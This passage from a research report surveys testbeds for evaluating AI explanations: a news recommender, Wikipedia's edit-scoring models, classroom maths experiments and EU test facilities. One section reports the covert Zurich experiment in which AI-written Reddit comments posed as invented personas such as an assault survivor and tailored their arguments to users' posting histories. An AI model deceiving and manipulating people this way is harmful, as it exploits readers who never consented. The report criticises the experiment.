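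The surveys can't show whether readers understood the system better. Only 28 of the 120 participants returned any, and Sun and colleagues treat the answers as descriptive. They report that the group with rewritten previews felt more in control by 16.67 percentage points, a gap that one person could produce in a group of six.

The experiment also shows a strength of POPROX, which supplied 24 internal readers for a pilot. One early preview compared a report of Virginia Giuffre's death with a story about a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". The team then required a closer match between stories before linking them. The stakes are low, but a preview can still be offensive or give a false impression of the news, and a pilot with people who know they are testing the system is an easy precaution.

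It is less clear how much of this help an outside team would get, because Sun and colleagues include members of the POPROX project and acknowledge that they had privileged access to its support.

### What clicks leave out

A good explanation should sometimes reduce clicks. If a recommender suggests a football story to somebody who hates football, an accurate explanation of why it did so will help that person skip the story. Judged by clicks, that explanation would be a failure and would score worse than a vague promise that the person will like the story.

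Counting clicks also misses readers who are satisfied without clicking. Higley and colleagues note that many people read only the headlines in a newsletter. In the study of rewritten previews, only 67 of the 120 participants clicked on anything in five weeks, and the statistical analysis left out the other 53. Some of those 53 may have read every headline, and others may never have opened an email.

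Other researchers share this worry about clicks. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, calls clicks an incomplete proxy for attention. Bart Knijnenburg, one of the researchers behind POPROX, told Clemson University that advertising "rewards clicks, not long-term engagement". But explanations that flatter readers can also keep them engaged for months, so measuring engagement for longer doesn't solve the problem.

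### Better measures

A more useful measure compares what an explanation leads people to expect with what they find. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) had people rate a book after seeing only an explanation of why the system recommended it, then again after looking at the book's details. If the first rating is 4 out of 5 and the second is 3, the explanation raised expectations one point too high. In their test with 34 people, a chart of how similar readers had rated the book, the kind of explanation that had performed best on MovieLens, led participants to expect too much. Explanations based on the book's content or on the person's own earlier ratings gave more accurate expectations.

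The average gap isn't enough, because it can be zero even when an explanation oversells half the books and undersells the rest. Researchers should also check whether the two ratings rise and fall together. Since the MovieLens predictions influenced users' later ratings, it would help to collect the second rating after a delay, without showing the explanation again.

POPROX uses surveys to measure what clicks can't, such as satisfaction and whether the newsletter meets readers' needs. It keeps the surveys short by asking one question on each subject and rotating the subjects over five weeks. Response rates have still been very low, and Higley and colleagues are considering rewards for unpaid readers who reply. Paying a random sample of readers to rate a few stories would probably be more informative than surveying everyone on Fridays.

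Researchers can also check some explanations without asking readers. POPROX experimenters run their own recommender, so they can inspect the model and rerun it. If the explanation for a recommendation is an earlier article in the reader's history, they can delete that article and see whether the recommendation changes. This test would catch explanations that are persuasive but false, though it wouldn't show that an explanation helps anyone. Researchers would then need to show readers only the explanations that pass.

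Besides clicking, readers can respond to an explanation by changing their topic ratings. POPROX lets them rate their interest in 14 topics and change those ratings at any time. An explanation that reveals a wrong assumption could prompt a reader to correct it, and researchers could measure whether later newsletters fit that reader's stated interests better. A comparison group would get the same controls but no explanation.

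The people who maintain a recommender may be better users than its readers for tools that examine a model's internals. Higley and colleagues noticed that their system favoured some topics over others, and they suspect uneven training data is the cause. They have relied largely on "taste-testing" the recommendations to judge whether readers' preferences work as intended, and they aren't satisfied with that. An interpretability tool could help them find the cause of the bias, and they could test the diagnosis by correcting that cause and seeing whether the bias disappears. Few people maintain any one recommender, so a proper comparison of tools would need engineers from several services.

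## Wikipedia and other volunteer communities

POPROX subscribers can adjust the news they receive, but they don't build or run the recommender. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors help build the models they work with, collect examples of the models' mistakes, and sometimes shut down a tool that uses the models badly. They also use these models for real work every day, so Wikipedia is an obvious place to test explanations. Other communities could play the same role, although a secret experiment on the discussion site Reddit in 2025 shows the risk of not asking them first.

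### How ORES scored edits

Edits to Wikipedia normally go live at once, and volunteers called patrollers look for vandalism and mistakes afterwards. ORES, a service the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2015, estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging. A separate model estimated whether the editor had acted in good faith, because a beginner who breaks a rule by accident needs a different response from a vandal.

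Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, estimate that checking all 290,000 daily edits to Wikipedia's language versions at ten edits a minute would take 483 hours of work a day. A model that picked out the riskiest tenth would cut this to about 48 hours. Halfaker led the team that built the ORES system, and the estimate assumes that people would otherwise check every edit, but even a much smaller saving would be useful.

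At one setting for English Wikipedia, patrollers using the scores reviewed about 12% of edits and could expect to catch three quarters of the damaging ones. Only about one in five of the edits they reviewed would be damaging, so an explanation that helped them recognise false alarms could save a lot of time.

Patrollers saw the scores through filters on Wikipedia's list of recent changes, or in tools written by other volunteers. Some volunteers wrote bots that acted on the scores, and researchers used the scores in their own studies. Anyone could request a score without permission, whereas in most living labs an outside team needs the host's agreement to reach users. But adding a new model to ORES required approval from its team, which never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers.

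### How editors found and explained mistakes

After ORES arrived on Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report its errors. Within hours, patrollers had begun sorting the false alarms by theme. One group involved "ha", a form of the Italian verb "to have", which was on the model's list of suspicious words because English-speaking vandals often type it as laughter. The ORES team removed "ha" from the Italian list but kept "hahaha".

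Editors also asked why ORES gave particular scores. In response, the team let users change one fact about an edit and see how that affected the score, a method it called feature injection. For one edit, ORES estimated a 6.1% chance of damage if the editor was registered and 8.8% if anonymous.

Feature injection, a simple explanation method, helped fix a real fault in ORES. Editors had complained that ORES was biased against anonymous contributors, so the team rescored a set of edits as if anonymous people had made all of them. One type of model classified nearly every edit as damaging, while another could still distinguish good edits from bad, which showed that the type of model was a large part of the problem.

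Sage Ross of the Wiki Education Foundation, which supports students who write for Wikipedia, also used ORES to suggest changes to students' drafts. His tool had ORES rate a draft again as if it had one more citation, image or heading, then suggested the change that would raise the rating most. Halfaker and Geiger don't report whether students' articles improved. A higher rating wouldn't prove that they had, because a student can raise it by adding a citation that supports nothing.

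Editors' judgement could also override the usual measures of accuracy. A volunteer on Basque Wikipedia noticed that a model for rating articles gave too much weight to category links, and the team removed them from the model. Its measured performance fell slightly, but editors said its ratings matched their idea of quality better. The editors may have been right, since the test data was imperfect too, but we can't tell without a blind comparison.

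### What the successor changed

The foundation has since replaced ORES with a service called Lift Wing. According to *Migrate Finnish Wikipedias VakauttajaBot to Lift Wing*, a page on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, the old models still ran on the new service, but the foundation encouraged tool builders to switch to new models called Revert Risk. These learn from records of which edits other editors reverted, or undid, so volunteers don't have to label thousands of examples by hand. This makes it easier to retrain the models and add languages. But people revert edits for many reasons besides damage, and a single risk score loses the distinction between a vandal and a well-meaning beginner.

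Wikimedia also left feature injection out of the temporary service that kept old ORES requests working, because it found no evidence in its logs that anyone relied on the feature. Usage figures can be very low even when a tool is very useful to a few people who audit a model.

The change also disrupted people who had built on ORES. An error report on Wikimedia Phabricator describes Finnish Wikipedia's feed labelling practically every edit "very likely bad faith" around the time of the move. Maintainers of tools for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, had to move them too, and one contributor to a Phabricator discussion doubted that Revert Risk would suit Wikidata. Researchers running a long trial would need the host to keep the old model available until they finished, or at least to warn them before replacing it.

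### Why a bad score does limited harm

Wikipedia saves every version of an article, so an editor can undo a mistaken revert in seconds. Usually a patroller also decides whether to act on a score. When neither safeguard is enough, the community can step in. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's bot called PatruBOT automatically reverted edits that scored above a threshold, but the threshold was too low and the bot removed many good edits. Editors reviewed its mistakes together and agreed that it should stop, and a volunteer administrator blocked it without help from the foundation.

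The harm to people is harder to reverse. Vandalism that a patroller misses can hurt the person an article describes. A newcomer whose first edit is removed may never return, even if someone later restores it. Halfaker and Geiger link a long decline in the number of editors to fast, impersonal quality control. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) described newcomers losing their contributions without explanation. Researchers who run a trial on live edits should therefore record whether wrongly reverted newcomers return, as well as how many bad edits patrollers catch. Testing on old edits would avoid harming anyone, but it couldn't show how a tool affects whether newcomers return.

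The risk also grows when software acts alone. The foundation's Automoderator uses Revert Risk to undo edits automatically, though each Wikipedia's administrators can adjust it or turn it off. The project plan on Wikimedia Phabricator set targets of 90% accuracy and a response from other editors to 90% of reports of wrongful reverts. An explanation is useful to people whose edits Automoderator undoes if it helps them decide whether to appeal and what to say.

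### Wikibench and the right answer

Any test of explanations on Wikipedia needs a way to decide which edits are damaging. ORES learned from labels that volunteers gave on a separate website, one person per edit, with no discussion. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, built a tool that lets editors create the test data together while they patrol:

1. A patroller who is already checking an edit labels it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. The patroller can also mark the label as uncertain.
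2. If the label differs from the one already recorded for the group, Wikibench invites the patroller to discuss it.
3. Any participant can change the group's label, but everyone keeps their own label alongside it. Wikibench doesn't settle disagreements by majority vote, because Wikipedia prefers discussion to polling.

Twelve editors tried Wikibench on English Wikipedia for a week and labelled 757 edits. They also rewrote the definition of "damaging" after disagreeing about whether adding too many links counts. Kuo and colleagues then checked 33 edits whose Wikibench labels differed from the old ones. Five other editors, who hadn't seen either set of labels, discussed these edits and agreed with the Wikibench labels more often than the old ones.

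With these labels, ORES did better than Revert Risk, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.79. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Revert Risk's developers had found the opposite when they tested both models on past reverts. In one case, Revert Risk correctly predicted that an edit would be reverted, but the edit had removed vandalism and the vandal had reverted it.

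The comparison gives good reason to doubt the developers' test, but it doesn't show which model is better. The 757 edits came from only 12 people and included a far higher share of damaging edits than Wikipedia as a whole. About 90 had also been in the older labelling project, so ORES may have seen some in training. Halfaker was also one of Wikibench's authors, so it would help if people with no connection to either model repeated the comparison.

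The disagreements may be as valuable as the agreed labels for testing explanations. Some edits divided editors who were all confident, which suggests that their standards differ. A patroller who disagrees with the group on those edits hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and an experiment that counted the disagreement as an error would penalise the explanation unfairly.

Kuo and colleagues also showed participants how the two models had scored ten random edits. One editor suggested that the AI might have missed an edit because people had been unsure about it too. Participants found the comparison informative, but the study didn't test whether it made them better at patrolling or at predicting the models' mistakes. Halfaker and Geiger's case studies don't test this either. The evidence from Wikipedia therefore shows that editors can find a model's faults, but gives little indication of which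 explanations help them.

### Online communities as testbeds

In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) propose extending this kind of partnership to other communities. They define a collaborative testbed as an environment where members are partners in experimenting with, debugging and deploying models, rather than passive research subjects.

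The proposal is about preference alignment, which means adjusting a model so that it does what people want. Developers often ask crowd workers which of two answers they prefer and combine the replies. Zent and colleagues object that the workers have no real stake in the answers, that preferences change, and that an average may suit nobody. Members of a community know the setting and have ways to settle disputes. The proposal rests on three foundations:

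- Researchers start from a community's existing rules, guides and wikis, which record what members have already agreed, so members don't have to explain everything from scratch.
- Members discuss the model's output in the places where they normally make decisions, and researchers treat that discussion as feedback.
- Working with a model changes members' idea of what a good result is. They update their shared guides to match, and researchers update the model. Zent and colleagues call these changes "collective meaning cascades", and the Wikibench editors' new definition of damage is an example.

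Zent and colleagues look for communities whose members believe their work makes a difference and depend on one another's contributions. The community should have lasting, visible goals, established ways to discuss problems, and preferably rules on reusing its data. A strong group identity helps, especially if members value different views over consensus. Communities must also be free to refuse, and some already ban surveys because researchers have sent too many. Zent and colleagues say the exact criteria are still an open question.

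They also answer four objections. They respond to the complaint that online communities are a niche by noting that Wikipedia and Stack Exchange supplied about 6.5% of the text used to train Meta's Llama. Their better reply is that researchers who claim a model is useful should test it in use. They concede that results from different communities will be hard to combine, and that the most active members may drown out quieter ones. They largely agree with the last objection, that researchers could use talk of partnership as an excuse not to pay.

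Much of this also applies to explanations, including the real task, the committed users and the habit of reading the rules first. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, volunteers on Chimp&See, who identify animals in wildlife photographs, see an AI's guess and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. They compare the heatmap with the features they themselves look for, and researchers use their comments to improve the model.

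In preference alignment, the standard is what members want, but an explanation can be accurate even if nobody likes it. If a heatmap highlights the trees behind a chimpanzee, volunteers can say that trees are a bad way to identify a species, but not whether the model relied on the trees or the heatmap is wrong. Researchers would have to check that another way, for example by blanking out the trees and running the model again.

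Open discussion can also spoil a controlled comparison, because members who don't get explanations will read about them from those who do. If the definition of success changes halfway through, early and late results can't be compared. The community should ideally agree on the task and the measure beforehand and discuss the explanations afterwards. Zent and colleagues also note that communities rarely permit deception. Placebos like those in the second fraud experiment would probably be acceptable only if members knew in advance that some explanations would be meaningless.

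### The secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025, when the forum had 3.8 million members, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, *Washington Post*). The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds.

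The researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments on Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as characters including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The technology site BGR reported that the bots also tailored arguments to people's posting histories.

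The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained to the university and demanded that the results stay unpublished.

Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had warned the principal investigator. The university later said that it would investigate and that the researchers had decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. It told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct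 undisclosed AI-based study*).

The forum already had a rule against this, and the researchers knowingly broke it. A university rule might have worked better. The ethics board could have required the researchers to get written permission from the moderators, who enforced the ban, before it approved the study.

Even with the moderators' permission, the researchers would have needed consent from individual members. A community can decide whether research may take place in its space, but it can't agree on a member's behalf to a debate with an invented assault survivor. The researchers could have recruited members who agreed to argue with a mixture of people and AI, without telling them which was which. The forum has since published guidelines for researchers. Zent and colleagues describe such guidelines as "effectively encoding consent", which is reasonable only for the community's consent.

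In a trial of explanations on Wikipedia, patrollers could sign up, but the newcomers whose edits they judge could not realistically consent in advance. Individual consent is therefore not enough, and the community has to decide whether the risk to newcomers is acceptable. Dutch Wikipedia's approach to ORES is a good example to follow. Its editors were hostile to a model for rating articles until they learned that one editor could use it without changing what others saw. They then approved a trial in which each editor could choose whether to switch it on.

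### What volunteers give and get

ORES could quickly save as much time as volunteers spend labelling edits for it. The English damage model used 19,445 labelled edits, which would take about 324 hours to label at a minute each. English Wikipedia gets about 142,000 edits a day, so on Halfaker and Geiger's assumptions the model would save that much time in under two days.

Evaluations are harder to justify to volunteers, because they do the work before anyone knows whether the tool helps. Kuo and colleagues offered participants up to $150 for two interviews and five days of labelling and discussion, and some refused the money because they saw the study as part of their volunteering. Everyone did more than the required 50 labels, and half did over three times as many. Participants said they learned from each other's reasoning, but all 12 had chosen to join, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that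 patrollers in general would welcome the extra work.

Participants also added a statement that any use of the data on Wikipedia beyond the project would first need a strong consensus. The organizers of a shared testbed would have to negotiate reuse at the start, or each new research group would have to ask volunteers for more of their time.

If explanations of edit scores help as little as those in the fraud experiments did, patrollers will gain nothing from the tool itself. Researchers should offer to pay them anyway, and could also give the community an organised list of the model's errors, like the one the Italian editors made, so that the model's maintainers can fix them.

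## Classroom experiments on a shared learning platform

Pupils who use ASSISTments, a free website for maths classwork and homework, can take part in an experiment by doing an assignment their teacher might have set anyway, whereas Wikipedia editors usually give up extra time to test a tool. Worcester Polytechnic Institute, a university in Massachusetts, offers the site as a public service, and outside researchers run experiments on it through a service called E-TRIALS. Many of these experiments compare ways of helping a pupil who is stuck, so they test explanations on the people who need them, although the explanations are about maths rather than a model.

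### How a study runs

ASSISTments immediately shows pupils whether an answer is right, and they can ask for help at any point. Many experiments take place in a "skill builder", an assignment that keeps giving problems on one skill until the pupil gets several right in a row, usually three.

Prihar, Syed and colleagues, in *Exploring Common Trends in Online Educational Experiments*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether hints on the area of a triangle work better as text or as video. The study would go roughly like this:

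1. The researcher takes the existing skill builder, adds both kinds of hint, and perhaps adds a short test at the end.
2. The researcher gets a letter from his or her own university's ethics board and publicly registers the plan. The E-TRIALS team checks the content.
3. ASSISTments puts the modified assignment in its library, and teachers set it as they would the original.
4. The software randomly gives each pupil text or video hints. Two pupils in the same class can get different versions.
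5. The researcher asks for the results and receives them without names. *Precise Unbiased Estimation in Randomized Experiments using Auxiliary Observational Data* (2021), which analyses 33 of these experiments, says the data include each pupil's version, performance, whether he or she finished, and earlier record on the site.

Researchers have been able to modify assignments in this way since 2005, and Zhang, Schuetze and Zengilowski (2025) describe E-TRIALS as a free tool. E-TRIALS's older *Participating Researchers* list includes 12 universities whose staff had begun building experiments and several groups that had already published. Prihar and colleagues count 103 experiments launched from 2019 onwards and pooled 50 of them, in which 30,408 pupils took part a total of 50,752 times.

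### Which explanations helped pupils

In several of the pooled experiments, pupils who needed help got either some form of tutoring or just the answer. The last column of the table shows roughly how far chance could move each result, calculated only from the number of pupils. It is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

| Help given instead of the bare answer | Experiments | Pupils | Effect on learning | Margin of error |
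|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step hints | 5 | 1,192 | Positive | ±0.11 |
| Worked solution to a similar problem | 3 | 765 | Positive | ±0.14 |
| The same, on video | 1 | 366 | Positive | ±0.21 |
| Problem broken into smaller questions ("scaffolding") | 7 | 2,010 | Positive | ±0.09 |
| The same, on video | 3 | 1,033 | Positive | ±0.12 |
| Worked solution to the problem itself | 1 | 85 | Not significant | ±0.43 |

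The worked solution to the problem itself is the form closest to an ordinary explanation, and it is the only one that showed no significant effect. But that comparison included only 85 pupils, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

Prihar and colleagues also compared how four kinds of help affected stronger and weaker pupils. Three of the four helped pupils with below-average records more than they helped stronger pupils, and worked solutions to similar problems had a significant effect only for the weaker group. A platform with thousands of users makes this kind of comparison possible, but three fraud analysts were too few for it.

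Video beat text overall across five experiments with 2,492 pupils. But when the team analyzed each kind of help separately, video was significantly better only for scaffolding. Prihar and colleagues suggest this is because a scaffolding video contains the next question, so a pupil has to watch it to continue. If so, the advantage may come more from making pupils pay attention than from video explaining things more clearly. That would fit the lunch experiment, where the proxy task made people study explanations they might otherwise have skimmed.

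Some plausible ideas didn't work. Motivational messages reduced learning in a comparison of 12,243 pupils. The team doesn't report a significant effect for messages that explained a common mistake (7,046 pupils) or for giving pupils a choice, such as the level of difficulty (12,789 pupils).

These effects are generally small. Prihar and colleagues say that effects above 0.1 standard deviations with very low p-values can probably be trusted, and that many of their findings are weaker. An effect of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. They also used the same data to test 19 questions, so at the usual significance threshold we would expect about one false positive even if nothing worked.

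### How the measure of learning can mislead

The pooled experiments measured learning in five ways, and nearly all the measures came from the assignment. The two most common were the score on a test at the end and the number of problems a pupil needed to finish a skill builder. To combine them, the team converted the number of problems, *x*, to √(3/*x*), so a pupil who finished in three problems scored 1 and one who needed 12 scored 0.5. Pupils who never finished scored 0. The team then put the scores from every experiment on the same scale.

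Giving dropouts a zero had a large effect on one result. Pupils seemed to learn more when they had to get only two problems right in a row, rather than three, four or five, but most of that difference arose because more pupils gave up on the longer assignments. Among those who finished, the requirement made no significant difference, and the team concludes that it doesn't affect their learning. That conclusion is a little too strong. Pupils were assigned to groups at random, but those who complete a longer assignment are probably more able or persistent than those who complete a short one, so the finishers are no longer random groups.

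A test of interpretability tools would face the same problem if some users ignored a slow explanation or abandoned the task. Researchers would need to decide beforehand how to score those users.

E-TRIALS warns its users about other problems. Pupils can show one another their screens, and in one experiment some pupils who weren't given special help texted friends for it. Such sharing usually makes a real effect look smaller. Novelty can make an effect look bigger, because pupils pay more attention to anything new. The researcher also can't see what the teacher was doing in the room.

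### Why ethics review is quick

US rules exempt some low-risk research from continuing ethics review. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(1)* describes the exemption for schools, which covers research on ordinary teaching methods that are unlikely to stop pupils from learning required material or make the assessment of their teachers unfair. Most comparisons of teaching methods qualify for this exemption.

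WPI's ethics board uses a similar test. Under E-TRIALS's *Terms of Use*, anything shown to ASSISTments users must be within normal teaching practice for school maths. A video hint or a worked example clearly meets this requirement. The E-TRIALS team will reject a study that asks pupils for identifying information, and survey questions that go beyond ordinary maths teaching may need further review.

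How much ethics review a study needs depends on how it reaches pupils. E-TRIALS's *Deploy your RCT independently, with our Teachers for Research & Feedback Group* describes the options (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). The simplest is to put the study in the library for any teacher to set. Researchers who do this may change only the help that pupils receive, and they need only an exemption from their own university. Researchers need a formal ethics review if they want to change the problems, work with particular teachers over weeks or months, or recruit their own pupils.

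E-TRIALS lists how nine universities classified such studies. Four decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects, and the other five exempted it on three different grounds, so all nine allowed it to go ahead. The platform saves a new researcher a lot of work because WPI has already approved the general arrangement, pupils already use it, and nobody has to handle their names.

The arrangement is weaker at informing people about the studies. Teachers who join a research group get a monthly newsletter listing the studies they can set. Pupils are assigned a version automatically, and E-TRIALS's terms and ethics guidance set no procedure for informing parents. UMass Amherst explains that American privacy law allows schools to share records without parents' consent for some studies done on a school's behalf. But researchers still have ethical duties when a study is exempt, and guidance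 from the University of Michigan (2024) gives informed consent as an example. Washington State University's *Exempt Category 1 Guidance* (2022) says researchers generally need the school's permission, and suggests an information night for parents. A notice at the start of the school year, with a way to opt out, would take little effort and make another secret experiment like the one on Reddit less likely.

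A bad hint does little harm, and a teacher can correct it in the next lesson, but the harm may go unnoticed for a while. The harm from motivational messages showed up in a pooled analysis of 14 experiments, and a single teacher would have had little chance of seeing it.

### Why the platform lasted

Teachers had reasons to use ASSISTments that were unrelated to research. It marks pupils' work, gives them immediate feedback and shows the teacher the most common mistakes. More than 50,000 pupils used it in the 2013–14 school year. The platform doesn't lose its users when researchers lose interest, whereas NewsREEL lost its live readers when the campaign behind it ended.

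E-TRIALS has also continued to receive funding, though from a series of grants rather than a permanent budget. It lists three grants from the US National Science Foundation and private money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, has funded a newer version that builds in preregistration, open data and open materials, with five research teams to try it out.

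Because every study exports its data in a similar form, researchers can combine experiments that different teams designed. They can also use records from outside an experiment to make its estimates more precise. A single laboratory with one class of pupils could not do either. *Precise Unbiased Estimation* covers the second method.

Shared software still needs maintenance. Prihar and colleagues could use only 50 of the 103 experiments since 2019. Many of the others were too unusual to combine, but some had been built incorrectly or had broken video links, so no pupil was ever randomised. Some of the links broke because YouTube made many older unlisted videos private in July 2021.

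E-TRIALS also has useful rules on testing commercial products. Researchers may test a product on the platform if their pay doesn't depend on the result, but those with a conflict of interest have to negotiate a licensing fee. To show what independent testing can do, E-TRIALS cites a 2014 study by Long and Aleven, which found that the makers of the maths game DragonBox had exaggerated how much pupils learned from it.

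### School testbeds for companies' products

Elsewhere, schools more often test whole products that companies bring to them. *Towards Systemic EdTech Testbeds* (Vanbecelaere, Adam and colleagues, 2023) collects the experience of organisations in Belgium, Britain, Sierra Leone, Switzerland and the United States. It was written for the Global EdTech Testbed Network, which began in 2022 with money from the Jacobs Foundation. The network holds workshops and publishes guidance, but does not run a platform like ASSISTments. According to Bett's *Global EdTech Testbed Network (GETN)*, it now reaches more than 500 people and organisations in 24 countries.

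The Global EdTech Testbed Network defines testbeds as "authentic school environments" for trying out new technology. The Swiss EdTech Collider, one of the white paper's partners, runs a national programme that matches schools with start-ups according to the schools' needs. Gebert Rüf Stiftung, a foundation that helped fund it, says the Collider's staff accompany each trial. Schools get help with a problem they already have and an early look at new tools, and the start-ups get feedback from teachers. The programme publishes its findings as "Good Practice Papers" that anyone can read.

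Starting from a school's problem is a good way to find willing users. But if each school tries a different product for a different purpose, the results can't show which product is best. The version that teachers tested may also soon be out of date, because their feedback is meant to improve the product.

Schools' main difficulty is finding the time and money to take part. *EdTech Testbeds*, which the British innovation charity Nesta wrote to help design a testbed in England, lists this among the barriers to better evidence, along with companies' limited ability to produce it. In Qatar, the education organisation WISE (2022) ran a pilot during the pandemic, when schools kept switching between remote and classroom teaching. It learned to build relationships with school leaders early and to keep checking that everyone still had the same expectations. A later WISE report (2025) recommended support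 for teachers, incentives for taking part and products that work in Arabic.

England has since made new plans. The scoping report *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025) treats a testbed as infrastructure that can host many studies, an approach closer to the ASSISTments model.

### Explaining a problem and explaining a model

A maths hint has to be correct and help the pupil learn, but an explanation of a model also has to describe the model accurately, even when the model is wrong. If a system marks a correct answer as a mistake, a clear lesson on triangles doesn't explain why the system did so. ASSISTments's results are therefore evidence about how people learn from explanations, and only indirectly about interpretability tools. They also come from one subject and mostly from a single assignment, so they don't show whether pupils remembered anything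 a month later.

The platform could still host a test of a real interpretability tool, probably with teachers as the users. Prihar and colleagues suggest adding a method such as Knowledge Tracing, which uses a pupil's answers to estimate whether the pupil has mastered a skill. Some teachers could see only that estimate, while others could also see which answers had influenced it most. A teacher who noticed that the estimate depended on two careless slips could ignore it and help another pupil instead. Researchers would then compare how well the two groups of classes did on a later test.

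Such a study would lose some of the advantages that make E-TRIALS cheap. The library route covers only changes to the help pupils receive, so the study would need partner teachers and a formal ethics review. Researchers would also have to randomise teachers instead of pupils. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, randomising 30 classes of 25 pupils provides only about as much information as randomising 130 pupils individually.

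## European test facilities and the Open Loop explainability trial

ASSISTments gives researchers ready access to pupils, but a company that sells AI to farms or hospitals usually has to find each test site itself. The European Union now subsidises networks of test sites for such companies, and the services offered include audits of a product's explanations. In Asia, Facebook's owner Meta ran a trial in which 12 organisations tried to explain their own AI products to outsiders. Both programmes work with real products, so a shared testbed might be able to borrow some of their arrangements.

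### How the European facilities work

The EU has four networks called Testing and Experimentation Facilities, or TEFs, covering farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. Each links existing places such as experimental farms, hospitals and laboratories. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* puts their budgets at €40 million to €60 million each and more than €220 million in total. Half the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund. The rest comes from national or regional governments, other EU funds and the participating organisations, according to the Commission. The Commission counts TEF sites in 16 member states.

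The health and farming networks both run from 2023 to 2027. If the other two also run for five years, the four together cost about €44 million a year, roughly double the highest estimate for DARPA's development teams.

The facilities accept technology at levels 6 to 8 on a nine-level readiness scale. At those levels, a product works in the laboratory but still needs testing in realistic conditions. For instance, a company with a prototype that spots lame cows could try it on a working herd, but a research group with an untested idea would be too early.

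### Who can buy a test, and at what price

Each site draws up a price list. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to common questions, says that small and medium-sized companies can use the services for free while the EU funding lasts. Larger companies pay the listed price. In practice, small companies don't always get everything free. For example, the farming network, agrifoodTEF, advertises its services as "for free or at a reduced price".

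The discounts depend on EU state aid rules, which restrict subsidies that could give one company an unfair advantage. If a test has a list price of €20,000 and a small company pays €5,000, the other €15,000 counts as state aid to that company. The facility has to pass all the aid it receives on to its customers through such discounts.

TEF-Health, the healthcare network, offers discounts under an exemption for small amounts of aid, which limits each company to €300,000 in aid over three years. The company must be based in the European Economic Area and have no owners from outside it. Evaluators score applications out of 100, with up to 20 points for whether the tests would bring the product closer to market, up to 15 for novelty and a feasible timeline, and none for whether anybody else would learn from the results.

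TEF-Health's price list gives a rough idea of what it costs to test a product with professional users:

| Service | Provider | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring an AI system's performance on test data | LNE, the French measurement laboratory | €6,000–12,000 |
| Designing an evaluation method for an AI system | LNE | €3,000–6,000 |
| Usability test of a medical device during development | Grenoble university hospital | €5,000–15,000 |
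| Final usability test of a medical device | Grenoble university hospital | €5,000–25,000 |
| Final usability test of a surgical device | Lyon's public hospitals | €22,000–44,000 |

The hospital prices are far higher than the cost of recruiting crowd workers. They seem reasonable for access to clinicians and clinical sites, but few academic groups could pay them repeatedly.

It is less clear who will pay once the subsidies end, though the European Commission required every network to plan for this. Larger companies are the obvious customers, but some participants the Commission polled at a workshop about the farming network pointed out that large companies have their own test farms. The networks could lose many of their users in 2028.

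The EU still seems to want more of these facilities. The consultancy Tiko Pro's listing of an EU funding call, *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, describes plans for at least one new facility for generative AI.

### An audit of explanations given to farmers

The farming network has nine main sites in nine countries, according to Interreg Central Europe's *Agrifood TEF* (2025). Two of its members, RISE in Sweden and Munster Technological University in Ireland, offer the service described in agrifoodTEF's *AI Explainability Audit*. The service assesses the explanations an AI product gives farmers for its recommendations, for example on crops, livestock or water use.

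The customer supplies documents about the system, examples of its explanations in various situations, and a description of the intended users. The auditors use their own expertise to review this material, and don't need the system's code or raw data. After two to four weeks, the customer gets a report on whether the explanations are accurate, consistent and easy to understand, with recommendations for improving them. Customers can also ask for usability tests with the intended users, or give the auditors a working demonstration of the product.

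Suppose a system recommends that a grower irrigate tonight because the soil is dry and no rain is forecast. An expert can judge whether that is a good reason to irrigate and whether a grower would understand it. The auditors can also compare examples to see whether the system gives contradictory reasons for similar fields. These checks are useful, and a company may well not have made them.

Documents alone can't show whether the dry soil affected the recommendation. The model may mostly follow the calendar, with separate software adding a plausible reason afterwards. If the soil happened to be dry, the explanation would look accurate. If the optional demonstration lets the auditors change the inputs, they could raise the soil moisture reading, leave everything else alone and see whether the advice changes. This test wouldn't require the code either, so the demonstration should be compulsory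 for any audit that claims to assess accuracy.

The customer also chooses the examples and could submit the clearest ones. The audit would be better if the auditors specified the situations, including some where the product gives bad advice. Even then, it wouldn't show whether explanations help farmers make better decisions.

Some farm decisions would make good low-risk tests. Watering one field unnecessarily for a night wastes a little water, and the grower can see the result the next day. The harm could be much greater if an explanation led a farmer to ignore a sick animal.

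agrifoodTEF's description of the audit includes no price, number of customers or findings. The report goes to the customer, so other researchers may not learn anything from an audit even if it is done well.

### How Open Loop ran its trial

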